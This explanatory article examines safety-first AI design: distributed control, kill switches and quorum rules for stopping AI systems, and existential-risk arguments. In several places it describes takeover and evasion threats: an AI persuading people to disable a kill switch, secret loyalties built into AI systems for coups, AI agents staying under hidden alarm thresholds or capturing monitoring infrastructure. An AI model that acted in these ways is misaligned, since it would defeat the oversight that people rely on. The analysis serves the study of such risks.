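# Safety-first design for AI systems: distributed control, human override and existential risk

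## What safety-first design means

Safety-first design is an approach to building powerful AI systems in which designers build in limits on a system's power, and the means to stop it, before anyone deploys it. In its full form, the approach also requires that no company, government or person control the system alone. It borrows from safety engineering, which developed for chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and from a newer literature on existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

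Philosophers have not settled the definition of existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys the candidates, which differ, for instance, on whether the loss is of humanity's potential or of expected value (the value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability). The permanence of the loss is what matters most to a designer.

### Harms that leave no second attempt

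Most safety rules come from accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) quotes the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood" to show how often organisations adopt a precaution only after a disaster. This works as long as someone survives to apply the lesson. Human extinction would leave no one to do so, and anyone who takes that risk seriously will want the safeguard in place before the first failure. But such a safeguard is hard to judge, because its designers have no record of such accidents to learn from and must rely on analogies, smaller incidents and tests.

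Smaller harms can be irreversible too. A developer who publishes a model's parameters for download, known as releasing open weights, cannot recall the copies. Other failures happen too fast for people to correct. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, describe a 2007 explosion at T2 Laboratories in Florida that killed four people. The reaction vessel normally ran at about 50 pounds per square inch, but its relief disc was set to burst at 400, which was far too high. By the time the pressure reached that level, nobody could have brought the reaction back under control, and the vessel failed within seconds.

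Kroll and colleagues reject the existential-risk framing. They say that talk of hypothetical future AI draws attention away from how accidents arise among people, organisations and machines already in use. But they also favour addressing safety early in design. They argue that it is best to build a system without points of hazard, and that AI research gives this approach too little attention. One can accept this argument for early design without believing any extinction scenario.

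### The chemical industry's version

Chemical engineers call this preference inherently safer design. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) illustrates it with a village near a river. The villagers can build on high ground, or on the flood plain and manage the water with walls and dikes, which need upkeep and can fail.

The modern doctrine followed an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, in June 1974. The main cause was a badly engineered bypass, but Murphy and Ackroyd note that the damage would have been much smaller if the plant had held a smaller amount of flammable cyclohexane, if the liquid had not been above its normal boiling point, or if the control room had been further away. Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI drew the general lesson in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". AIChE (2012) summarizes his advice as eliminating hazards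 where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them.

The toxic gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984 showed the danger of ignoring this principle. The chemical that escaped was an intermediate used to make the final product, and storing it was convenient but not essential. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, if the plant had used the chemical as it was made, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, compared with the hundred tons held in the tank. Within a year, many companies had cut or eliminated such stocks.

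Engineers now group the options into four types: substituting a safer material, minimising the quantity, moderating the conditions and simplifying the plant. Timing matters for all of them, especially substitution, because a team far into a project can rarely change its solvent or raw materials. The options also involve trade-offs. For example, a solvent with a lower boiling point can protect against a runaway reaction, but it is often more flammable.

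*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) lists inherently safe design alongside safety margins and procedural safeguards, and gives two ways to achieve it: using models that people can interpret, and excluding input features that have no causal relation to the outcome. Explaining an opaque model afterwards does not make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule the model applies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists "safety by design" among the methods that AI can borrow from other fields.

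The analogy is limited because pesticide makers could stop storing the hazardous intermediate and still sell the pesticide, whereas a powerful AI system's capability is often both the hazard and the product. Strictly applied, Kletz's standard would require a less capable system or one with access to fewer things. An off switch is added protective equipment, however early designers include it. Safety-first design therefore borrows more from chemical engineers' practice of considering safety early than from their practice of removing hazards. Added equipment can still work, as it did when a vessel exploded at a West Virginia insecticide plant in 2008. A tank of the chemical released at Bhopal stood nearby, and a debris shield and water cannons installed for that purpose kept the accident from spreading.

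### Three separate claims

Safety-first design means that designers build in safeguards from the start, no single party controls the system, and people can stop it. This last condition is human override, the power of an authorised person or group to slow, change or stop a running system.

A system can satisfy any one of the three claims and fail the other two. Suppose a river authority uses an AI system to open and close the gates of a dam. In one version, engineers build in a cap on the speed of the gates from the first day, but a single firm runs the system and nobody can interrupt a release once it has begun. In a second version, five towns along the river share control and must all approve any new instruction. The designers set no cap on the gates, however, and the towns can't stop a release in time because it takes an hour and they need a day to agree. In a third version, one firm runs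 the dam alone, starts with no safeguards, and adds a stop button after the first flood. People can then stop the system, but control isn't shared and the safeguard wasn't part of the original design.

The towns' problem has a real counterpart in blockchains, which are shared ledgers that thousands of independent computers maintain together. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on one such network. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), halting that program when it went wrong in 2016 required a contested split of the entire network. Hu and Rong (2026) describe AI agents that run on this kind of infrastructure and hold their own cryptographic keys. No party can override such an agent unilaterally, because the underlying technology resists the attempt. Shared control is supposed to stop anyone from acting alone, but it becomes a problem when no group can act together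 in time either.

Governments want more than the ability to stop a system. A system is governable if someone can be held responsible for it and someone can actually change or stop it. Hu and Rong (2026) point out in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that every major framework for governing AI presupposes a developer, deployer or operator who answers for the system, and they argue that decentralised AI may leave no such party. The capped dam meets only the first condition, because its owner is easy to find and sue but cannot halt a release.

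### Three meanings of "decentralised"

Much of the dispute over shared control comes from the word "decentralised". Computer scientists have used it for more than half a century, but Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026), in *Defining Decentralization*, find that it still has no universally accepted definition. Their running example is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server that combines them. Machine-learning papers widely call this decentralised because the data stay with their owners, but its communication links are centralised because every device depends on one server. Szeląg and colleagues propose stating each time what the claim is about, such as ownership or authority. Discussions of AI control need to separate three meanings.

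Spread authority means that several parties must agree before a decision about the system takes effect. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that recommends changes to hospital patients' drugs. If a drug's helpful dose is close to a harmful one, a second clinician must independently review and co-sign the change. Authority can be spread in this way even if the software runs on a single computer.

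Spread infrastructure means that the system runs on many machines, in many places or under many owners. In June 2026 a project called Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion parameters across thousands of graphics processors, from high-end machines to consumer gaming hardware, according to Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). That article is a commentary by an enthusiast, but the scale is consistent with *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which cites start-ups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Spreading out the machines does not determine who decides what the model does, because one company could direct all of them.

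Spread capability means many independent parties each own and run a powerful system. The clearest example is an open-weight model on a private computer. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts this private copy with networks that split one request to a model among many machines. Such a network at least has an identity that outsiders can monitor, while the private copy has no supervisor and shares no monitoring with other copies.

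These ways of spreading control differ in what it takes to stop the system. If authority is spread, stopping it may require several signatures. If infrastructure is spread, the stop command has to reach enough of the machines, and if capability is spread, each owner has a separate system to stop. So even if two signatures are safer than one, that is no reason to publish a model's weights. Control can also be spread in one way but not another. Szeląg and colleagues note that the computers behind a cryptocurrency, a standard example of decentralisation, may all sit in one data centre. Whether spreading control lowers existential risk depends on which kind is meant and which danger one fears most.

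### Two architectures from December 2025

Two proposals published in December 2025 turn the principle into specific measures. *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely* (Tao, 2025) draws on decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. It proposes five pillars: alignment with the user's preferences, compliance with society's rules, human control, limits on AI's rights, and relief for side effects such as job loss. Six mandates support the middle three pillars. Developers would build three of the mandates into the AI, and society would establish the other three.

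| Mandate | Where it sits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compliance | Inside the AI | Existing ethics, laws and regulations constrain the system's decisions |
| 2. Intervention option | Inside the AI | People can override a system whose actions could cause material damage or death |
| 3. Resource authorisation | Inside the AI | The system uses a person's money, power or other resources only with that person's permission |
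| 4. Identity | In society | AI has its own class of identity, distinct from that of humans |
| 5. No resources | In society | AI owns no money, property or company shares |
| 6. No office | In society | AI neither votes nor holds official positions |

Resource authorisation also serves as the kill switch, and Tao distinguishes two kinds. One cuts the power to whatever the AI moves, such as a car's motor. The other cuts the electricity to the chips on which the AI runs. For chatbots and similar models, the companies that host them would have this duty, since users do not control the data centres.

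Tao also considers the objection that a system cleverer than its overseers would find a way round the switch. Tao replies that software can act on the physical world only through controls that people have digitised, so disabling an analogue switch would require physical work on the hardware. Tao concedes that the AI could persuade a person or command robots to do that work, and proposes severe penalties for human helpers and the same built-in mandates for robots. This concession undercuts the word "completely" in the title, because a persuasive system would work through the "residual human errors" to which Tao claims to reduce AI risk.

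The evidence consists of argument and examples from self-driving cars. Waymo's taxis have a "Pull Aside" button, and a Tesla driver who takes the wheel switches off Autopilot. Tao infers from the number of Waymo rides that at least some passengers accept this degree of control. This is evidence only of what customers tolerate, and it comes from vehicles that don't resist the button. In fatal night-time Tesla crashes in California and Texas, drivers failed to take over even after repeated reminders. Tao reads this as a case for better design and training, but it also shows that a working override may not prevent deaths if the driver doesn't use it.

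Two features of the scheme fit poorly with existential risk. Tao would let market forces, perhaps with recognition from a regulator, set the threshold of harm above which a system needs an intervention option. Markets learn by trial and error, which doesn't work when the harm is irreversible. Tao also describes the mandates as independent of one another, but acknowledges that resource authorisation fails if an AI can own resources. The scheme is strong on built-in safeguards and override but barely addresses shared control among humans. Tao wants people outside the industry to write the law, but none of the six mandates requires two people to agree on anything.

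Kang and colleagues set out ten criteria under a central "control plane", a software layer that every exchange between AI components must pass through. The criterion on human governance requires the system to accept an override from an authorised operator at any time, and actions above a set level of risk need approval from more than one qualified person. Other criteria cover machine-readable policies, flagging uncertain cases for human review, reversible updates and tamper-evident records.

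The main example follows a recommendation to adjust a patient's blood-thinning drug. The control plane checks that the message is well formed and tests it against clinical guidelines. It then checks the active policy, which requires review by two clinicians. No order can reach the pharmacy until approval is recorded. In a second example, the policy engine blocks a payment of $2.3 million to an unapproved country on three separate grounds: the amount, the destination, and the lack of authority of the component that requested it.

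The design divides authority over individual actions but concentrates enforcement in one place. Kang and colleagues centralize enforcement deliberately, because components that communicate directly can bypass the checks. This exposes the system to common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. An intruder who controlled the control plane could remove the second signature, the spending limit and the override together. It is unknown whether the design would withstand such an attack. Kang and colleagues use hypothetical hospital and payment cases, and they leave empirical validation to future work.

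Later proposals have begun to address the lack of evidence. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) separates powers among AI agents that write the rules, fixed software that executes them, and humans who adjudicate. It tests this model in a pre-registered experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents drawing on a shared pool of resources. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a design in which every autonomous act must be authorised, audited and reversible. It offers no measurements but is unusually exact about what the design guarantees. Every act that passes a checkpoint carries a verified authorisation, provided that every path to action has a correctly working checkpoint, the cryptographic keys are intact, and the act carried out is identical to the one approved.

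## When spreading control lowers existential risk and when it raises it

A control plane like the one Kang and colleagues propose gives an attacker a single target, and so does an AI developer that pulls far ahead of its competitors. People who favour decentralisation worry about this, usually because they have in mind a takeover, which requires a great deal of power. Their critics worry that each additional owner of a dangerous system might misuse it or lose control of it. They are usually thinking of weapons and leaks, where one owner is enough to cause the harm.

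### The case for many controllers

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argued against a then-dominant view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. In that view, which they take mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the first AGI improves suddenly and takes over, so humanity's best hope is to have given it the right goal. They object that philosophers have disagreed for thousands of years about what people should want, and that AGI will probably arrive before philosophers agree. They argue that if designers know enough to shape what the first AGI does, they should also be able to stop it from seizing sole control. The three propose that designers then deploy many such systems at once, for different owners with different goals.

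That last step is weaker than it looks, because deploying many systems at once requires the leading laboratory to give up its lead and its rivals to cooperate. One laboratory could, in principle, give its own system a safe goal. Still, the argument establishes that a plan has a single point of failure if it works only when one goal is exactly right.

A second premise is that concentrated power invites seizure. Peterson and colleagues borrow the philosopher Karl Popper's point that political thought advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and asked whether there had to be a single ruler at all. Someone who plans a coup today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and they can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. Leaders could deploy systems that are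 loyal to them personally, a developer could build a secret loyalty into a system that others use, or a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities to itself.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that even the most abhorrent societies in history relied on people, which left people some influence and meant that a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. A dictatorship staffed by software would not have this weakness. It might last indefinitely, which would make the coup that created it an existential disaster rather than only a political one. But this argument supports distributing authority over AI at least as strongly as it supports distributing AI capability. For example, a rule that several people must approve any military use of an AI system makes a coup harder without giving anyone else a copy of the system.

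The third premise is that rivals check one another. Peterson and colleagues describe civilisation as an existing superintelligence, a network of people, firms, states and machines that has no single goal and can solve problems no individual could. Most dealings within it are voluntary, and people rarely enter a deal that they expect to harm them, so it tends, imperfectly, towards changes that benefit someone and hurt nobody. New AI systems could join this network, with none of them strong enough to dominate. Civilisation has already survived the arrival of corporations and nation states, which are far more capable than any person.

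The precedent of corporations and states is not very reassuring, because they consist of people, who strike, leak, vote and resign. Peterson and colleagues also say their scheme requires much better computer security. Without it, an AI could break into its neighbours' machines instead of bargaining with them.

### Attack, defence and the vulnerable world

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has built a general position called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, around that condition. He introduced it in a 2023 essay on techno-optimism and developed it in *d/acc* (2025). He proposes speeding up technologies that protect people more readily than they harm them, and favouring those that need no central authority. Examples include air filtering, software with mathematical proofs of correctness, and Community Notes, which lets social media users add context to misleading posts.

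Buterin thinks free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easier, he expects a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest. He therefore criticises supporters of decentralised AI who neglect defence. Spreading AI widely may prevent the particular dictatorship they fear, but it leaves a constant risk of catastrophe or of a self-appointed protector who never steps down.

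In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers what would happen if attack had a large advantage over defence. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody could uninvent it. He imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Governments could ban physics research or confiscate glass, but the method would still become known, and some people would use it.

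The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, civilisation will at some point become extremely likely to be devastated, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

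Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to cause a catastrophe with the technology. His general remedy is extremely effective policing combined with strong global governance. He illustrates this with a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones that software monitors in real time. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he thinks people already know them well.

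This argument counts against distributing capability, but not against distributing authority. If an AI model could guide any user through building a weapon of mass destruction, publishing its weights would come close to drawing a black ball.

Buterin replies that central authorities are often the source of the danger. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air, and he expects governments to exempt their own militaries from AI safety rules. Bostrom's remedy also does not match his threshold for devastation, which is any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, but it might not recover from a surveillance system whose operators could never be removed. Someone concerned only with existential risk could therefore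 accept the hypothesis and still reject the remedy. This argument is weaker against a stricter version of the hypothesis that Bostrom also mentions, in which the default outcome is itself an existential catastrophe.

Despite their different conclusions, Bostrom and Buterin both want protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones. But Bostrom thinks good timing will not help if destruction still has the advantage once technology is mature. Buterin regards legal liability and a pause mechanism in AI chips as stopgaps, because he expects a laptop to do within five years what only a supercomputer can do now. They differ mainly on whether defenders can use the time gained to build lasting protection.

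Buterin's evidence, from the year ending in January 2025, consists largely of new tools, such as open-source vaccines and better ways to isolate untrusted software. He does not measure how much safer these tools have made people. His most detailed example is a story set in 2042, in which a pandemic fades within two months because people heed their pocket air testers. The same essay contains evidence that capability is spreading quickly. SB-1047, a Californian bill, set its main threshold at models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a state-of-the-art model for about $6 million.

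Most of the techniques needed for computer security date from the 1960s and 1970s, according to Peterson and colleagues, but defenders have mostly not used them. One operating-system core, seL4, has a formal proof of its security and withstood a full-scale simulated attack that no other software had survived. But the world's software is built on older systems that are expensive to replace. Small companies rely on attackers preferring larger targets, and large companies manage their weaknesses without fixing them. Peterson and colleagues expect organisations to respond to a major breach by spending even more on the familiar methods that failed.

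AI may make better foundations easier to build. Buterin reports that writing software had become significantly easier in the two years before his essay. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes CaMeL, a 2025 system that protects AI agents from malicious instructions hidden in what they read. A separate program controls where data can go, so even if the model follows a malicious instruction, it cannot move data in ways the rules forbid. Strong defences are therefore possible in at least some areas. The case for decentralisation also depends on people installing them faster than attackers improve, and neither Buterin nor the DeepMind team compares those speeds.

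The balance may also differ by field. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, whereas people have to be vaccinated individually. For biology, Bostrom suggests a centralised defence in which a few closely monitored firms synthesise DNA for everyone else, so that laboratories do not buy their own machines.

### One mistake among many owners

Disaster can happen even when everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their estimates of an action's value. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for the whole group. In 1859, many people in Australia could have released wild rabbits, and it took only one person to do it. Thomas Austin, a grazier who thought a few rabbits could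 do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose an action is harmful, and each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one worked example, the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then gets it wrong about 16% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. Publishing a model's weights has this structure, because one developer's decision is enough and can't be reversed.

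The same logic works against caution when any member of a group can block an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. A sole owner of powerful AI could likewise block good uses as well as bad ones. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that unilateral action is beneficial on the whole. This is plausible for reversible actions, such as publishing an unpopular theory, but much less so for irreversible ones.

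Agents can address this problem without giving control to a single owner. They can share their evidence, or each can require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, two agents should act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1. Developers could also keep their separate systems but agree that none will release a dangerous model until several of them approve.

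### Twenty developers

The formula also shows why people can agree about how reliable developers are and still disagree about decentralisation. Suppose 20 developers each run a powerful system with a 1% chance of a serious failure over some period. If any one failure causes the disaster, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18.2%, compared with 1% for a single developer.

Suppose disaster happens only if at least three developers fail, perhaps because the working systems can overpower one or two rogue ones. The risk falls to about 0.1%, a tenth of the risk from a single developer. Or suppose one failure is enough to cause disaster, but the other developers repair 95% of failures before the damage becomes permanent. Each developer then contributes a 0.05% chance of disaster, and the total is about 1%, the same as for one developer.

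To match a single developer's risk, a group of N developers must repair roughly 1 − 1/N of its failures, so the required share rises from 80% for five developers to 99% for a hundred. Sole control may also add a risk that someone seizes the only system and keeps it for good. If the chance of that is 2%, the single developer's total risk is about 3%, and the group of 20 matches that risk if it repairs about 85% of failures.

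All of this assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one developer's failure doesn't make another's more likely. But developers copy each other's methods and buy the same chips, so they can share flaws. In the extreme case, all 20 share one flaw, and either all fail or none do. The table compares that case with independent failures and adds a case in which haste doubles each developer's chance of failing.

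| What it takes to cause the disaster | Independent failures, 1% each | Independent failures, 2% each | One shared flaw, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer fails | 18.2% | 33.2% | 1% |
| At least three fail | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1% |
| Any one fails, and the others do not repair it (they repair 95%) | 1% | 2% | 1%, as no sound developer is left to make repairs |

If one failure is enough to cause the disaster, a flaw shared by all 20 developers lowers the risk, because they no longer fail independently. If the disaster requires three failures, the same flaw makes it ten times more likely. Even if only a fifth of each developer's 1% chance of failure comes from a shared flaw, the chance that three or more fail rises from 0.1% to about 0.25%.

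The 2% column is there because developers may race each other. A developer that fears losing its lead may cut back on testing, and its rivals may then do the same. Customers can add to the pressure. Tomašev and colleagues point out that safety checks can make an AI agent slower and more expensive, which puts safer agents at a disadvantage. Peterson and colleagues describe a worse problem with advanced nanotechnology, to which they "see no simple answer". Even if every country would prefer a shared defence system, each may strike first because it fears that another will.

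Centralising control does not clearly prevent a race, since developers or states may compete to be the one in control. Buterin makes this objection to the proposal that the United States should win a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. He prefers limits that bind everyone equally. But he thinks that under any general slowdown, whoever cheats most will get ahead, so equal limits would work only if outsiders could verify compliance.

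### When nobody fails

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that fits none of the rows in the table because it doesn't require any developer to fail. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the future through small improvements in AI, without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to take power. Making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

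They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these systems need human work. Wages have made up about 60% of output in the United States for over a century, and consumer spending, which depends largely on wages, about 70%. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on close human oversight will lose to firms that do not. A state that is funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes these changes harder to stop.

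In the milder outcome, people stay rich but no longer direct the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that arises from many agents, without a single culprit or defining event. This is a serious problem for the third premise of the case for decentralisation, which relies on competition to keep AI systems in check, because here competition causes the harm. Rivals cannot fix this, because any firm that held back would lose business to the others.

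Peterson and colleagues foresaw part of this. They accept that human work may lose nearly all its economic value, and propose giving people tradable rights to unclaimed resources in space so that everyone owns a share of the growth. That could keep people from poverty, but it answers Kulveit and colleagues' concern only if owning a share also gives people a say in what the economy does, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

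Another reply is that societies could halt the process once they see the harm. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. If governments can interrupt that progress, the outcome is not inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the same pressures weaken the governments that would have to act.

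Some advocates of decentralisation hope instead to build AI that strengthens individual workers. *The New AI Policy Frontier* is sympathetic but doubts that the incentives favour it. In chess, a person with a computer could beat a computer alone for only a short time. AI companies want to sell complete artificial employees, because customers who reorganise around them find it hard to switch. Governments will also be reluctant to give up control of a technology they consider vital to national security.

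Giving all AI to one owner would end the competition, but an owner who needs no human workers would still have little reason to share power with them. The risk of gradual disempowerment therefore weakens the case for decentralisation but does little to support central control.

### Safety in populations of agents

The DeepMind proposal is an attempt to design a population of AI agents that stays safe as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues begin with what they call the patchwork AGI hypothesis, that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. In their example, four agents produce a financial report. One coordinates the work, one searches for news and company filings, one extracts the figures and one runs code to analyse the trends. Together they can do something that none of them can do alone. Developers who test each agent separately could miss such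 an ability, and there may be no clear moment when the network reaches general intelligence.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the agents trade in a controlled market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which laid the groundwork for this idea, classifies agent markets by whether people designed them or they arose spontaneously, and by how freely they interact with the human economy. By default, the world is heading for a spontaneous market that interacts freely with the human economy. A fully sealed market would be safer but of little use, because the agents' economic value comes from their effects outside it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore favour a market with a limited number of monitored channels to the outside.

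The design has four layers of defence. The first is the market's own rules. Each agent has a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, and before taking on risky work it pays a deposit, which it forfeits if it behaves maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers slow or halt trading when activity looks dangerous. The second layer sets minimum standards that each agent must meet before it can enter the market, including a reliable way for authorised people to shut it down.

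The third layer is monitoring. Overseers look for clusters of closely linked agents that might be turning into an "intelligence core", and keep some of their alarm thresholds secret so that agents cannot stay just below them. The fourth is outside institutions, such as liability law, insurance and measures against any group of agents that gathers too much computing power.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the layers provide strong protection only if they fail for largely unrelated reasons. The 0.1% figure for 20 developers depends on the same assumption. It may not hold, because many agents could be copies of one model and share its blind spots. Some of the safeguards also rely on AI judges, which a similar attack might fool. Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments and say that many measures still need to be developed.

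A new argument for decentralisation is that overseers may find it easier to regulate visible transactions between agents than to align the hidden reasoning of one very capable system. But someone has to run the identity register, the monitors and the circuit breakers. If powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself captured this infrastructure, they could switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons. A design that spreads capability among thousands of agents therefore reintroduces the risk of a central takeover.

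Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* suggests dividing oversight among several levels. Near Valencia, Spain, farmers' associations allocate the water within each canal, and a tribunal that has met for at least five centuries settles disputes between them. Similarly, doctors could govern medical AI through their professional bodies, while higher authorities handle problems that no profession can. The institute says one of these problems is securing the weights of the most advanced models, which requires coordination within or between states. If thieves could cause a catastrophe with one stolen model, the 18.2% row applies, and everyone's risk depends on the laboratory with the weakest security.

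## How control is split among several parties, and how the split fails in practice

A laboratory can keep the only copy of a dangerous model and still divide authority over it. Banks, armies and election officials divided authority this way long before AI, and most proposals for AI borrow their methods.

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to carry out a single act. To launch a nuclear missile, for example, two officers turn separate keys, and the locks are too far apart for one person to reach both. The hospital co-signature that Kang and colleagues describe follows the same rule. Separation of duties splits a task into steps and gives each step to a different person. In an accounts department, one employee orders goods, another approves the payment and a third checks the bank statement, so an employee who invents a supplier needs help to pay it. An AI developer could likewise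 let one team train a model, another test it and a third release it.

Either method prevents one corrupt or mistaken person from causing the harm alone, but neither makes the second person look carefully. For example, a clinician may sign whatever a trusted colleague proposes without checking it.

### Splitting a key

Cryptography can enforce a rule of this kind without guards or locked rooms. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among several people so that a quorum can recover it and a smaller group learns nothing about it. In a k-of-n quorum, at least k of the n key-holders must agree before an action happens.

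Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The first person receives f(1) = 10, the second f(2) = 13 and the third f(3) = 16. The dealer then destroys the record of the line. By combining their values, the first two people can see that the line rises by 3 at each step, so f(0) = 10 − 3 = 7. Any other pair can recover the same number.

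A single point doesn't reveal the secret, because a line can pass through that point from any starting value. With ordinary whole numbers, though, a share leaks a little information. The second person knows that 13 is the secret plus twice the slope, so the secret must be odd. Real schemes prevent this by keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime number. With the prime 17, each of the 17 possible secrets fits the second person's share with exactly one slope, so the share doesn't make any of them more likely. A quorum of three uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and a quorum of k uses a polynomial of degree k − 1.

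Splitting the key into shares protects it only until someone combines them. Whoever runs the computer that combines two shares learns the key, the number 7, and can use it alone from then on. Threshold cryptography avoids this by having each person use a share to compute part of a signature or decryption, so the full key never exists in one place.

Even experts can choose the wrong quorum. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the decryption key. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the design required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost their part, so nobody could read the result, and the association voided the election. heise online's *WTF* comments that the cryptographers evidently worried much more about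 collusion than about locking themselves out. Graham Turner, of the news site Digit, reports that the association then adopted a quorum of two out of three and wrote clearer procedures for trustees.

Requiring only two of three trustees to decrypt votes, instead of all three, reduces the risk from lost keys but increases the risk from corrupt trustees. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, the chance that the votes cannot be decrypted falls from 5.9% to 0.12%. But if each trustee also has a 2% chance of being corrupt, the chance that there are enough corrupt trustees to decrypt votes on their own rises from 8 in a million to about 1,200 in a million.

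### Choosing a quorum to stop a system

The same trade-off arises when people share the power to stop an AI system. Suppose seven people hold keys. Each votes to stop with probability 0.8 in a real emergency, since some will be asleep or unconvinced, and with probability 0.05 in a false alarm. If they decide independently and each votes to stop with probability p, the chance that exactly i of them vote to stop is C(7, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(7 − i), where C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of seven. Adding up the terms from i = k to 7 gives the chance of a stop when k votes are required. The third column of the table adds a 10% chance that something misleads all seven in a real emergency, so that none of them votes to stop.

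| Votes needed to stop | Real emergencies stopped | Real emergencies stopped, with a 10% chance that all seven are wrong together | False alarms that cause a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 90.0% | 30.2% |
| 2 | 99.96% | 90.0% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 89.6% | 0.38% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 87.0% | 0.019% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 76.7% | 6 in a million |
| 7 | 21.0% | 18.9% | less than 1 in a billion |

The best row depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose false alarms are ten times as common as real emergencies. Requiring two votes is then better than requiring three only if a missed emergency does more harm than about 94 needless stops. A missed emergency that could end in extinction easily exceeds that threshold, and the same reasoning would even justify letting any one person stop the system. But if the system halted in 30% of false alarms, operators would soon look for a way around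 the switch.

Designers can also require agreement to run a system, for instance by making key-holders keep renewing its permission. If k of n people must agree, n − k + 1 refusals stop the system, because only k − 1 people are left to agree. With seven key-holders and five approvals needed, three refusals are enough, so the row for three votes applies. For two refusals to be enough, running the system must require six approvals.

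The drawback is that silence now counts as a refusal. If each of the seven is unreachable 10% of the time, requiring five approvals causes an accidental lapse at 2.6% of renewals, or more than once a year with weekly renewals. Requiring six raises that to 15%, or about eight times a year. The cryptographers' election was an extreme case because all three trustees had to act, so one absence was enough to stop the count.

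### One event that defeats every key-holder

The third column shows the effect of a common-cause failure. If all seven people watch the same monitoring screen and it misses 10% of real emergencies, no quorum can stop more than 90% of them. Adding more people who watch the same screen would not raise this limit. A second monitor, built separately, that caught half of the missed emergencies would raise it to 95%.

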